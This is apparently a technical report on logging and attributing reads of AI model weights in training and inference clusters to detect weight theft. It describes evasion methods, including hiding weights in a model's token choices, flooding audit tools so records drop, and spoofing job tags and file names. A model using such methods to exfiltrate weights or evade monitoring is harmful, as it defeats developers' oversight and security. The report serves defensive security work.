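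Lustre keeps the names, permissions and locations of files on one set of servers and their contents on another. To load a checkpoint, node 206 opens the file through the first set and then fetches the contents directly from the second. The changelog comes from the first set, so it can record that a user on node 206 opened the checkpoint, but not how much of it the node then read.

A log entry for opening a file is weak evidence of theft, because a brief look at the file produces the same entry as a full copy. A program can also keep a file open for weeks and read it repeatedly while producing only one entry. The servers that hold the contents may count the bytes they send to each machine, which helps measure how much each machine read, but these totals don't necessarily show which file the bytes came from.

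Storage administrators who read the disks directly leave no entry in these logs, so the developer again has to rely on encryption and the key log.

### The operating system on each node

Nearly all large clusters run Linux, whose core, the kernel, controls programs' access to files and networks. A program normally opens a file by sending the kernel a request, known as a system call.

Administrators can record these requests in two main ways. The Linux audit subsystem writes a record whenever a system call matches a rule they have set, such as one covering any attempt to open a file in the checkpoint folder. eBPF is more flexible because it lets them attach small programs to chosen points inside the kernel, for example to count bytes or follow one process across several actions. Neither records weight reads until someone writes the rule or loads the program.

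Unlike storage logs, kernel records can identify the program that read the weights. If a storage log shows that node 206 read the checkpoint under the engineer's account, a kernel record can show whether the standard inference program or an ordinary copying tool opened the file. With eBPF, a developer could also record that the same process then connected to an address outside the cluster.

These records still don't track the data inside the program. After opening a file, a program can ask the kernel to map it into memory, and can then read it without making a system call for each read. The program can also pass the open file to another process, which can read it without ever opening it by name. An audit rule that covers only opens would attribute all access to the first process.

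Some fast storage software runs as an ordinary program and mostly bypasses the kernel, communicating directly with the network card or drive, because going through the kernel for every read takes time. Kernel auditing may then record that the software started, but not which checkpoints it fetched. Other systems move data from storage straight into GPU memory. The kernel may still open the file, but the contents never pass through the node's main memory. A developer that adopts either technique should check what its kernel audit still records, ideally by loading a test file and looking for the entry.

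An administrator with full control of a node can also turn off its auditing, so kernel records are least reliable for tracking access by the people who run the machines.

### GPU memory and the cluster network

A model reads its weights from GPU memory for every word fragment it generates. Recording these reads would be infeasible and of little use, because they are part of normal operation. The concern is that a program could copy the weights out of GPU memory to save or send them. The copying itself requires no file open, storage request or new key.

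RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings gives users full access to the weights, which would break its SL3 rules. Those rules let authorized users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. That software is also a good place to record reads, because the developer can log each call to it.

However, a record of individual calls can be misleading. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time. Each call reveals almost nothing, but a user who repeats it enough times obtains the entire model. RAND also mentions code that runs the model with any loss function (a formula that scores the model's output) the user chooses and returns the result. An engineer could easily use this code to extract the weights. Logging either interface would require adding up how much information each user had received,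 which would be difficult to calculate for the second.

Transfers between machines are even harder to record. Large clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory without involving the second machine's processor. Software on both machines sets up the connection but doesn't handle the transfers that follow, so the second machine's operating system has nothing to log for each one. The same is true when GPUs in one server exchange data over their own direct links.

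Recovery from an in-memory replica and weight transfers in reinforcement learning may both work this way. The best record of these transfers would come from the software that starts them. A developer could modify its training program to log the version, sender and receivers each time it sends a set of weights. This log would cover only software that writes to it, which an attacker's program would not do.

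Network flow records provide a partial check from outside. A flow record summarizes the traffic between two addresses, usually with the times, the protocol and the number of bytes. It doesn't include the data itself, so it can't be used to tell weights from training data or from the gradients that GPUs exchange during training. Nodes in a training cluster routinely exchange terabytes, so an extra copy of the weights would be very hard to find there. Monitoring tools built for ordinary internet-style networks also may not cover the specialized network between GPUs.

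Flow records are much more useful at the edge of the cluster. If node 206 sends 350 gigabytes to an outside address, a security team should want to know why, whatever the data is. Flow records are also often off by default, and some systems record only a sample of the traffic, so the developer should check how its own setup is configured.

The SL5 draft would add another place to log activity inside the cluster, because it requires accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data over encrypted links. A developer could log each successful authentication to show which chips had been able to exchange data with each other. The log would not show what they exchanged, but an unknown chip could not join the group without an entry.

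### Copies that nobody registered

All of these logs depend on the developer knowing where its weights are. Suppose a researcher copies a checkpoint to a spare server and forgets about it. The main store records one read, on the day of the copy. If the researcher saved a decrypted version, later readers need no key, and the spare server probably has no audit rule for the file because nobody expected it to be there. A thief who finds the copy can then take the whole model without creating a weight-access record.

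RAND's rules on copies get stricter with each security level:

| Level | RAND's rule on copies | What it means for logging |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Log which account accessed the weights or their storage unit, and when | Covers only the places where the developer has set up a log |
| SL2 | Keep weights only on servers; prevent copies that break the rules, or search the network for them regularly | Untracked copies may exist, but the developer has to look for those that don't comply |
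| SL3 | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places; several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy | Every legitimate copy begins with a record |
| SL4 | Keep weights only in physically separate setups with defined connections to the outside | The developer has a short list of connections to monitor |
| SL5 | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, or in special hardware that cannot output them | Few people or programs can make a copy at all |

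At SL2, RAND explicitly accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies of the weights on other servers, as long as those copies meet the same security requirements. Regular searches would help find copies that don't, but they can miss a copy that someone made and deleted between two searches. They can also miss a copy in a different form. For example, a tool that looks for files with the same hash won't find a checkpoint that someone has split in two or converted from 16 bits to 4.

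SL3 is the first level at which a developer could have a complete list of its copies of the weights. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that the developer should record each copy and fix the number of copies in advance. If a search then finds a copy without an approval record, the developer knows something has gone wrong. At SL2, such a copy might just be one a researcher made during ordinary work.

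A separate list of controls from RAND includes a central inventory of models in production, which on its own would leave out checkpoints from unfinished training runs. It also sensibly recommends regular backups of the weights, but each backup is another copy that needs an inventory entry, its own access log and preferably its own key.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security targets, Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027. It plans to use AI to search these records for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. Copying a checkpoint ought to count as a critical activity, though the summary of the goal doesn't specifically mention weight reads. Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell how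 much the records will cover.

### Weights that leave through the model's answers

An inference server legitimately holds the weights and sends data to the outside world all day. An attacker who controls one could therefore steal the weights by hiding them inside ordinary responses, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack.

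The method hides data in a language model's choice of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. An attacker can replace the random choice with a deliberate one. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, the server might choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice using the service as a customer collects and decodes the responses, which still read normally.

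None of the logs described so far would contain anything unusual. The server loaded its weights legitimately, perhaps weeks earlier, and the flow records show a customer receiving text. But the attack is slow. At one hidden bit per token, sending 1.4 terabytes would take about 11 trillion tokens. An attacker could speed it up by hiding more bits in each token, but that would make the token choices less natural and easier to detect.

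The defense is to check whether the responses really came from the model. A developer can save the prompt, the response and the random numbers that the server was supposed to use, then run the model again on a trusted machine. If the server returned the model's real output, the second run should produce nearly the same tokens. Small differences can occur because GPUs round numbers, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the result slightly, and sometimes this changes which token is picked. An attacker can try to hide data within these differences, so the developer has to know how large they normally are.

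Rinberg and colleagues identified the legitimate sources of variation and developed two ways to estimate them. They state that their scheme can provably limit this kind of theft, under certain assumptions about which parts of the system to trust, and that strong protection adds very little cost for the provider. They tested it on open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is more than ninety times the size of the largest, so the results are encouraging but don't show how well the method works on a frontier model in a busy service.

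*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses "anytime-valid" statistical tests, which a monitor can check after every new response without increasing its overall risk of a false alarm. Ordinary tests lose that guarantee if someone keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks suspicious, which is close to what a monitor that runs all day has to do.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has begun to build such checks. In an update dated October 19, 2026, it reported a prototype that runs on its production inference systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of model weights. It also reported that it had begun signing all of its internal token traffic. Anthropic now calls this work "inference verification" rather than "provable inference", because the old name suggested only one way to be confident that tokens are genuine and it thinks there are several.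 Keri Warr, a co-author of the study by Rinberg and colleagues, works at Anthropic.

Signing and verification protect against different attacks. With signing, one component attaches to the tokens a code that only it can produce, and later components check the code to detect any changes made along the way. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the server that chose the tokens, because a message hidden in them before signing would still pass the check. Detecting that requires verification, which checks the tokens against the model. The prototype is designed to do this.

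Anthropic says that signing has already caught one extremely rare and harmless fault, which is decent evidence that the checks work on real traffic. The update doesn't include the prototype's error rates or the share of responses it checks. Anthropic's stated aim is high assurance in the integrity of its tokens. Detecting stolen weights would be a valuable side effect, but a system built for integrity may not be sensitive enough to detect an occasional hidden bit.

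If the machine that verifies responses does so by rerunning the model, it needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must also register and log. Verification covers only the model's responses. An attacker who controls an inference server might send the weights as a file over a separate connection, and the developer would need flow records or an egress limit to deal with that.

### Which observation points cover which paths

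The table below assumes that the developer encrypts its registered copies, has jobs decrypt them, and has turned on every log. "Job only" means that the scheduler records the job but not the read. Only the last row also requires inference verification.

| How someone obtains the weights | Scheduler | Key service | Storage log | Kernel audit on the node | Network flow records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
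| A job loads a checkpoint from storage | Job only | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the storage software bypasses the kernel | Bytes only |
| An engineer downloads a checkpoint to a laptop | No | Yes, when they decrypt it | Yes | No | Bytes only |
| Someone copies a checkpoint to another cloud bucket | No | Only when they decrypt it | Yes, sometimes with the destination | No | No |
| An administrator reads the storage disks directly | No | Only when they decrypt the data | No | No | Only if the data leaves the server |
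| A node receives a replica or updated weights by RDMA | Job only | No | No | Connection setup at most | Bytes at most |
| A program copies weights out of GPU memory | Job only | No | No | Only if it then saves or sends them through the kernel | Only if it sends them over the network |
| Someone reads an unregistered, decrypted copy | Only if they use a job | No | No | Only if a rule happens to cover the file | Only if the data crosses the network |
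| A server hides weights in the model's responses | Job only | No | No | No | Looks like normal traffic |

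## How many records a large cluster produces

A log of each time a job opens the weights is small even on the largest clusters, but logging everything the machines do produces so many records that the software collecting them often slows the machines down or loses most of the records. A developer therefore has to decide how much detail to keep about each read and what should happen when the software can't keep up.

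### Three levels of detail on one training run

Two formulas give the volume of a log:

- records per day = servers × events per server per second × 86,400
- bytes per day = records per day × bytes per record

Meta has published enough about one training run to use it as an example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days and says that a single GPU failure may force the whole job to restart. The cluster had 16,384 GPUs, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). With eight GPUs per server, a common arrangement, that would be 2,048 servers.

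Suppose each GPU has its own process, and the developer stores a 1-kilobyte record whenever one of these processes opens the checkpoint. If every interruption restarted every process, the run would produce 466 × 16,384 records, or about 7.6 million, over 54 days. They would take up 7.6 gigabytes, and each server would write about 70 a day. A checkpoint often consists of many files, so the real number could be higher, but the log would fit on one ordinary drive even if every process opened 100 files.

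To find out how much each process read, the developer could log one record for each mebibyte (about a million bytes) that leaves storage. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so a full checkpoint would be about 4 terabytes if it used ten bytes per parameter, as Kimi K3's does. If the processes divide one checkpoint between them rather than each reading all of it, loading it once would create 3.9 million records, and 466 restarts would create 1.8 billion records, or 1.8 terabytes of logs.

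The most detailed option is to log programs' system calls. The volume then depends on how many calls a server makes per second. Sekar, Kimm and Aich provide the best available measurements in *eAudit*, a study of audit tools under heavy load. They configured auditd, the standard Linux audit program, to log 80 kinds of system call. A three-minute run of a mail-server benchmark produced 26 gigabytes of records averaging 850 bytes each, or roughly 170,000 records a second. To estimate daily volume, they assumed that a normal server averages a tenth of that rate, or about 17,000 records a second.

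At that rate, 2,048 servers would produce 3 trillion records a day, or 2.6 petabytes. That is about 30 gigabytes a second, roughly five times the speed Feng and Bertoncini saw when saving checkpoints to shared file systems.

| What the developer logs | Records in 54 days | Size | What the records add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each process that opens the checkpoint | 7.6 million | 7.6 GB | Which process opened it, and when |
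| Each mebibyte read from storage | 1.8 billion | 1.8 TB | How much each process read |
| 80 kinds of system call on every server | 160 trillion | 138 PB | What each program did before and after the read |

The last row is much less certain than the others because Sekar and colleagues ran their benchmark on a small two-core computer. A GPU server might make far more or far fewer calls per second. Even at 1,000 calls a second per server, the log would grow by 150 terabytes a day, and it would still omit RDMA transfers between machines.

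### Larger clusters

Training runs have grown since Llama 3. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a little over half the Llama 3 rate. For 100,000 GPUs, however, they give one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. That is nearly three times the number expected from the smaller cluster's rate, assuming both have eight GPUs per server.

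If all 100,000 processes restarted 80 times a day, they would open the checkpoint 8 million times. The records from one day would outnumber those from all 54 days of Llama 3 but take up only 8 gigabytes. Logging every mebibyte would produce about 1.5 terabytes of records a day for a model of 2 trillion parameters, the size Salpekar and colleagues mention in one example.

According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance's ByteRobust system detected an even higher count of 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. Training was still productive 97% of the time, so the lost time averaged about six seconds per failure, and most failures can't have stopped the whole cluster for long. Even if a developer recorded an open by every process after every failure, the log would reach only 370 gigabytes.

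Better recovery methods reduce the number of opens but make them harder to log. In Meta's new design, the cluster trains several copies of the model side by side, and a failure restarts only the copy that contains the broken machine. The recovering GPUs fetch the checkpoint directly from other GPUs, so the training software would have to write the record.

Adding such records should be practical, because Meta already collects much more data from its training software. A diagnostic tool fetches data about GPU communication from every GPU at intervals of 5 to 20 seconds, and Salpekar and colleagues report that this doesn't affect training performance. The data is usually less than a megabyte per GPU and stays in the servers' memory only temporarily. A developer could collect a short record of each weight transfer the same way and send it to permanent storage.

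### Inference fleets

Inference servers generally keep no training state, so they are simple to restart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning cluster in which a failed generation server is back within a minute because it only has to load the weights.

The hypothetical fleet described earlier has 1,000 servers, each holding the 1.4-terabyte version of Kimi K3 on eight GPUs. If every server restarts once a day, the processes open the weights 8,000 times, which produces 8 megabytes of records. Logging each mebibyte read would produce 1.3 billion records a day, or 1.3 terabytes. This is 40 times the daily figure for Llama 3 because every inference server reads the whole model, while the training processes share one checkpoint.

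If a faulty update made all 1,000 servers crash and reload every ten minutes, the log of opens would grow by 48 megabytes an hour and the detailed log by 8 terabytes an hour. The developer has to size the logging system for bursts like this, because an investigator might most want the records when there are unusually many reads.

### What happens to audit tools under load

An audit tool usually captures events in the kernel and passes them through a queue to an ordinary program that writes them to disk. If events arrive faster than the program can write them, the queue fills up. The documentation for *go-audit*, an alternative to auditd, explains this under a common error message and suggests that a larger queue may help, but that reducing the amount of data is best.

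In tests by Sekar and colleagues, the tool CamFlow lost about 66% of the events it should have recorded in the mail-server benchmark, and another tool, ProvBPF, lost 98%. Auditd lost none, apparently because it held programs back until it could catch up, and those programs ran five to eight times slower. Sysdig, a popular monitoring tool, lost over 95% of events in the worst case on a 12-core machine.

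The same team built eAudit to avoid these losses. Handing a record to the writing program takes about 0.8 microseconds, and waking that program takes another 2.9. A tool that does both for every system call can handle only a few hundred thousand calls a second, while a busy multicore machine can make millions. By default, eAudit puts 100 records in each message and wakes the program once every eight messages, which reduces the time for both steps to around 0.01 microseconds per call. Its records are also shorter, averaging 17 bytes, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for auditd, partly because eAudit uses one byte for the event type and leaves out most of the time stamp when that part hasn't changed.

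With these changes, eAudit recorded about 17 million system calls a second on 12 cores without losing any. Excluding benchmarks designed only to make as many calls as possible, programs took an average of 5.8% longer to finish.

Two later studies repeated parts of this work. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) compared eAudit with the researchers' own tool, Nitro, and with QuickLog2, which adds tamper detection to auditd. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools by triggering a known number of events and counting how many reached the log.

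| Tool | Loss in Sekar and colleagues | Loss in Zhao and colleagues | Loss in Houssel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | None | 0–5% | None |
| Nitro | Not tested | 0–2% | Not tested |
| Tools using auditd | None, but programs ran 5–8 times slower | 31–98% (QuickLog2) | 91–99% (SPADE) |
| CamFlow | About 66% on the mail-server benchmark | Not tested | 95–96% in two workloads, none in the third |

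The results for auditd differ so much that its settings probably matter. Sekar and colleagues tried every setting that affects performance and kept the best, while Houssel and colleagues left each tool at its defaults. QuickLog2 and SPADE also add their own work. A developer that turns on auditd without testing it under load could get either result.

The results for eAudit look good, but a GPU server may have many more processor cores than these machines. Sekar and colleagues warn that eAudit might need further changes to work with more than about a dozen cores. Zhao and colleagues used 36, which may be why they found some loss where the original study found none.

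Lost records matter most if they describe an attack. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) examined several recent audit systems in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* and concluded that slow logging pipelines kept these systems from recording the vast majority of attack events.

### What filtering, aggregation and sampling destroy

A developer can avoid overloading its audit tools by recording less, but each way of doing so destroys some evidence.

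Filtering keeps only the events that match a rule, such as opens of files in the checkpoint folder. It adds less overhead when the tool applies the rule early. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical workloads in separate containers (isolated environments for programs) and logged only one. In a test that started many programs, overhead was 0.45% when the tool attached only to the relevant container, 0.85% when it checked every event before recording it, and 1.66% when it recorded everything and filtered afterwards.

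The early filter uses the fewest resources because the other events never reach the tool, but nobody can recover those events later. If a developer logs only what happens inside a training job's container, an administrator who logs in to the server and copies the checkpoint from outside the container leaves no record. Filtering out refused requests also saves space, but it removes evidence of someone testing which files they could reach.

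An attacker can also evade a filter that relies on file names. Houssel and colleagues explain that a program can change the name in its own memory after the audit tool has read it but before the kernel uses it. The log then shows a harmless file name even though the program opened the checkpoint. Audit tools can resist this by attaching to the kernel's later security checks, which run after the kernel has made its own copy of the name.

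Aggregation replaces many records with a summary. For a weight store, a good summary would include the process, the file, the times of the first and last read, and the total bytes read. If the developer stored one summary for each open, the Llama 3 log would grow from 7.6 million records to about 15 million, or 15 gigabytes. That is less than a hundredth the size of the mebibyte log, and an investigator could still tell a full copy from a brief read. The investigator would lose the order of the reads and which parts of the file they covered. The byte total would also have to come from a component that observes all the data, which a kernel tool may not.

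Removing duplicates is a riskier form of aggregation. A variant of Nitro does not log a system call if the same process recently made the same call with the same arguments, usually within the past second. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced overhead by a further 34% on average. But a program that copies a checkpoint may make the same call repeatedly to read one mebibyte after another from the same open file. If the tool treats these calls as duplicates, the log loses most of the evidence of how much the program copied.

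Other methods try to drop only harmless activity. Sekar and colleagues describe one, Winnower, that learns normal behavior and works particularly well when many machines run the same application, as they do in a training cluster. But a thief's job may look like all the others, and Winnower would then drop its records too. Some methods drop only events whose removal doesn't break the chain of cause and effect between programs and files. These are safer for an investigation, but they need processing after capture, so they don't help if the queue is already overflowing.

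Sampling keeps a random fraction of records, so it can measure large flows but misses rare events. Suppose a developer keeps 1% of records and a thief copies 350 gigabytes. A log with one record per mebibyte would retain over 3,000 records of the theft. A log with one record per file opened would have a 99% chance of retaining none if the thief opened a single file, and a 37% chance if the thief opened 100. Developers should therefore keep every record of the weights being opened, which is practical because there are so few.

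Compression is the only method here that loses no data. In one benchmark, it reduced eAudit's log from 430 to 141 megabytes. However, analysts generally can't search compressed records until they unpack them.

### Dropping records, slowing the job or stopping it

When the queue fills up, the logging system can drop records, make programs wait, or stop the work. The NIST controls leave this choice to the developer.

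Dropping records gives attackers a reason to overload the audit tool, even though it does no immediate harm. Sekar and colleagues point out that attackers can wait for busy periods or create their own load that looks like ordinary work. Neither would be difficult on a training cluster. Every restart causes a burst of activity on thousands of servers, and on 100,000 GPUs the next restart is at most minutes away. Someone with permission to run jobs could also submit one that reads and writes small files as fast as possible, then copy the weights while the audit tool discards most of its records.

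Slowing programs down preserves the records, but training is unusually sensitive to delays. The Llama 3 paper notes that a single slow GPU can hold up thousands of others, so an audit tool that slows one overloaded server could delay the entire run. If the 5.8% slowdown from eAudit's more ordinary benchmarks carried over fully to training, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose about 139,000 GPU-hours a day. The real loss would probably be lower, since the GPUs do most of the computation and the audit tool runs on the CPUs. Securing each record before the program continues would cause a larger slowdown. According to *HardLog*, sending every record to safe storage immediately slows a machine too much to be practical, so existing systems send records in batches, often tens of seconds later.

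Stopping the run briefly is fairly cheap. Salpekar and colleagues report that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes, or about 17,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $33,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour. If the developer saves a checkpoint first, the run loses little other work. The run already fails 80 times a day, so one extra stop each week would increase interruptions by less than 0.2%.

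RAND cited a cost of $78 million for training GPT-4. If a theft cost the developer that much and stopping the run would prevent it, a $33,000 stop would be worthwhile whenever the chance that a logging failure was hiding a theft exceeded about 1 in 2,300. The comparison is crude, because a stolen model isn't a total loss to its developer and a theft could also harm other people, but it suggests that a developer should take an unexplained failure of the weight log seriously.

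A long stop would be expensive. Each hour would waste 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000 at the same price, so a weekend-long stop would cost nearly $10 million. Automatic stops would also let an attacker halt the run by breaking the log. If the audit program on each of 12,500 servers failed once a year, the cluster would have 34 failures a day, and stopping the whole job for each would increase interruptions by over 40%. It would be better to treat a server with a broken audit program like one with a broken GPU and replace it with a spare.

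If the log fails, a developer can refuse new reads of the weights and let running jobs continue, but a job that can't reload its checkpoint stops at the next hardware failure. The Llama 3 run would have lasted less than three hours on average. A run on 100,000 GPUs would last about 18 minutes, unless it could recover from copies in other machines' memory, which would move the weights again without a working log.

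For most failures, the developer can avoid this choice by putting records of weight files being opened in a separate queue. A server in the Llama 3 run would have produced under 4 megabytes of these records in 54 days, so it could hold all of them in memory if the connection to the central log failed. A flood of other events would then overflow a different queue. The developer could drop some of those events, provided it counted them, and stop only if the weight log itself failed.

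### How long to keep the records, and what it costs

The US government tried keeping nearly everything under M-21-31, a 2021 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) that set logging requirements for federal agencies. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, rescinded it on May 22, 2026, on the grounds that keeping huge amounts of data with no clear use was neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies.

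Under the new rules, agencies must keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. Analysts can use searchable data immediately, but they may first have to get retrievable data out of an archive. The memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its minimum requirements specify six months, but the maturity level that agencies must reach within 320 days of the government's forthcoming guidance requires only three.

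Agencies must collect logs that let them determine how much data an incident affected, a quantity that NIST's basic list of record contents omits. These rules don't bind private developers, but following this one would improve a weight log.

The table below estimates the cost of keeping logs for the new periods, six months in searchable storage and another six in an archive, for a cluster like the one that trained Llama 3. It assumes illustrative prices, not any provider's rates, of $20 per terabyte per month for searchable storage and $2 for the archive.

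| Log | New data per day | Data kept | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens of the checkpoint | 0.14 GB | 52 GB | Under $1 |
| Each mebibyte read | 33 GB | 12 TB | About $130 |
| System calls, with eAudit's 17-byte records | 51 TB | 19 PB | About $205,000 |
| System calls, with auditd's 850-byte records | 2.6 PB | 930 PB | About $10 million |

The estimate leaves out the software that indexes and searches the logs, which can cost more than the storage. It also leaves out the processor time and network capacity needed to collect the logs.

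A year may be too short to keep a weight log, given RAND's warning about long intrusions. Five years of checkpoint-open records would take up about 260 gigabytes, so a developer could keep them all searchable. System-call records are too large for that, but a developer could keep them for a few days on the servers that handle weights and copy the relevant part to long-term storage after an alert or a suspicious open.

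## Tying a read to a job and a person

A storage log might show that an account called "training" read 350 gigabytes of a checkpoint from node 206. If thousands of jobs share that account, the record doesn't identify who read the weights. To find out, an investigator has to trace identifiers from one system's records to the next, and this can fail at any step.

### The chain of identifiers

A complete chain has six links:

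1. The storage log names the machine that read the weights, and a record on that machine names the process (the running program).
2. The process belongs to a numbered job.
3. The scheduler's record of that job names the account that submitted it and the login session it came from.
4. The login record shows when and how someone signed in to that session.
5. The staff directory matches the account to a person.
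6. An approval ticket shows whether someone else agreed to the read.

The developer has to record most of the links between a read, a job and a person as they happen. Linux reuses process numbers, for example, so "process 41877 on node 206" may refer to a different process a few days later.

### From the read to the job

Slurm, a scheduler used on many large clusters, gives each job a number. It can also put all of a job's processes into a control group, a Linux feature for managing several processes together. Any new process that the job starts joins the same group. If a script in job 8821 starts a second script that opens the checkpoint, the second script's control group still identifies the job as 8821. The standard Linux audit record doesn't include the control group, so recording it requires an eBPF program or similar tool.

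A job number can also cover more than one attempt. If a node fails and Slurm puts the job back in the queue, the job keeps its number but may restart on different machines. A weight-access log should therefore include the start time of each attempt.

The Lustre parallel file system can tag each request with a job number, which the requesting machine copies from the program's environment (the settings a program receives when it starts). The storage servers can then count the bytes each job reads, which is more useful than a total for the whole machine. By default, Lustre deletes a job's counts after about ten minutes without activity, so the developer has to collect them regularly.

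Job tags in a program's environment are easy to fake because users control that environment. Someone in job 8821 could label a copying program as job 8822 before starting it. Normally, only the system administrator can move a process into another job's control group, so the developer should compare each process's tag with its control group and investigate any mismatch.

### From the job to the person

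When someone signs in to a Linux machine, the system can attach a login identifier to the session. Every process started from that session inherits the identifier, even if the person later switches to another account. If an engineer signs in as herself and then switches to the administrator account, the audit record shows both that account and her original login identifier. An administrator can normally change the identifier, but Linux has a setting that locks it once it is set.

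The login identifier usually doesn't follow a job to the machines that run it. The engineer signs in to a login server and submits her job, and Slurm's program on node 206 starts the processes. That program started when the machine booted, with nobody signed in, so the processes it starts usually have no login identifier. The investigator has to use the job number to trace them back to the login server. Slurm's record of a current job includes the machine and session the job came from, but a developer should check that Slurm's long-term records keep those fields too.

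Many inference fleets use Kubernetes, which runs software in pods (groups of containers that share a machine). Kubernetes can give each pod its own short-lived token that identifies the pod and its service account. Kubernetes rejects the token once the pod is deleted, but a storage service that checks only the token's signature may accept it until it expires.

The token doesn't name a person, and the record of who created the pod may not either. An engineer usually asks Kubernetes for a job or a service, and a built-in program called a controller then creates the pods. The investigator has to trace the pod back to the original request and find out who made it. If an automated release system made the request, the investigator has to continue the search in that system's logs.

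The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists another option, SPIFFE, a framework that gives programs cryptographic identities. In SPIRE, the software that implements it, a helper on each machine gets details from the operating system about the program requesting an identity. If the details match a registered description, the program receives a certificate, often valid for only about an hour, so a thief who copies the certificate and its key can't use them for long.

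A SPIFFE identity often names a role such as "checkpoint loader", which a thousand copies of a program may share. The storage log should therefore also include the certificate's serial number, and the issuing system should record which machine and process received that certificate.

### Where the chain breaks

If several people share an account, a read logged under it can't be traced to one person. RAND bans people from sharing accounts even at SL1, but a service account may still belong to a whole team. A developer could give each service account a named owner, but the owner may not have started the job and may since have left the company. Recording who submitted each job is better, whatever account the job uses.

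Someone with administrator access to a Linux machine, known as root, can break nearly every link on that machine between a read and its job or person. With root on node 206, the thief can act as any user, move a process into another job's control group, and copy tokens and keys from memory. Many file systems also accept whatever user number the machine sends them. The thief could therefore make a read look like the work of any job running on that node. But root on node 206 doesn't give the thief control of the scheduler or the storage servers, so the records kept there might show that a job expected to read 350 gigabytes had read 700.

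Long-running services make it hard to tell who requested a read. Suppose an engineer asks a service to convert a checkpoint from 16-bit to 4-bit precision. The service reads the checkpoint under its own account, perhaps weeks after someone last restarted it. The storage log correctly records that account but doesn't identify the engineer. To link reads to the people who requested them, the service has to record who made each request and attach a request number to the reads that follow.

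A job can also start other jobs. A training run might submit an evaluation job after every checkpoint, and that job might submit several more. Since the submissions come from a compute node, no login session is attached to them. The developer can require every job to record the IDs of its parent job and of the first job in the series. Without these IDs, an investigator has to work out which jobs were running on the submitting node at the time, and there may have been several.

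### Five records of one read

In the example below, job 8821 reads its share of a checkpoint on node 206. The names and numbers are invented, and all times are in UTC.

| Where the record comes from | What it contains | What links it to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Storage server 14 | Account "training" on node 206 read 350 GB of checkpoint 61 from 03:12:07 to 03:13:17 | Node, checkpoint and time |
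| Monitoring program on node 206 | Process 41877, in job 8821's control group, opened checkpoint 61 at 03:12:07 | Job number |
| Scheduler | Account akim submitted job 8821 at 02:58:40 from session 5512 on login server 3; the job started on nodes 203 to 206 at 03:12:05 | Login server and session |
| Login server 3 | A. Kim's account opened session 5512 at 02:41:15 with a hardware security key | Account |
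| Approval system | B. Osei approved A. Kim's request to evaluate checkpoint 61 at 02:55, valid until 06:00 | None |

The storage log shows only a shared account and a machine. Together, the five records show that Kim's account submitted the job and that Osei had approved an evaluation of that checkpoint. The investigator would repeat the first two steps for the other three nodes, which should account for the remaining 1.05 terabytes.

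Two of the links are weak. The ticket matches the job only by account, checkpoint and time, so if Kim submitted two jobs that night, the investigator couldn't tell which one Osei had approved. The scheduler could fix this by requiring a ticket number for any job that reads weights. The storage and monitoring records also have no shared number, so the investigator has to match them by node, checkpoint and time.

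### How a wrong clock blames the wrong job

If the monitoring program on node 206 was overloaded and dropped its record, the investigator has to check the scheduler's records to see which job was on the node at the time of the read. The previous job, 8820, ended at 03:12:02. Job 8821 started at 03:12:05 and began reading at 03:12:07.

The result depends on how far the storage server's clock is behind the scheduler's:

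| Storage clock is behind by | Recorded start of the read | What the investigator concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 03:12:06 | Job 8821, correctly |
| 3 seconds | 03:12:04 | No job was running, so something is wrong |
| 6 seconds | 03:12:01 | Job 8820, wrongly |

If the storage clock is behind, a job's read can be logged at a time when the previous job was still running, and the investigator will blame the previous job. This happens when the clock error exceeds the gap between the jobs plus the time the second job waited before reading. Jobs usually load their weights soon after they start, so an error only slightly larger than the gap may be enough. If the storage clock is ahead, a read near the end of one job can appear to belong to the next.

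A clock can report the time to the millisecond and still be six seconds wrong, so precise time stamps don't prevent a read from being matched to the wrong job. Under NIST's AU-12(1), the developer chooses how closely records must agree in time, and a sensible choice is well below the shortest gap between jobs on one node. The developer can also make the scheduler leave a few seconds between jobs.

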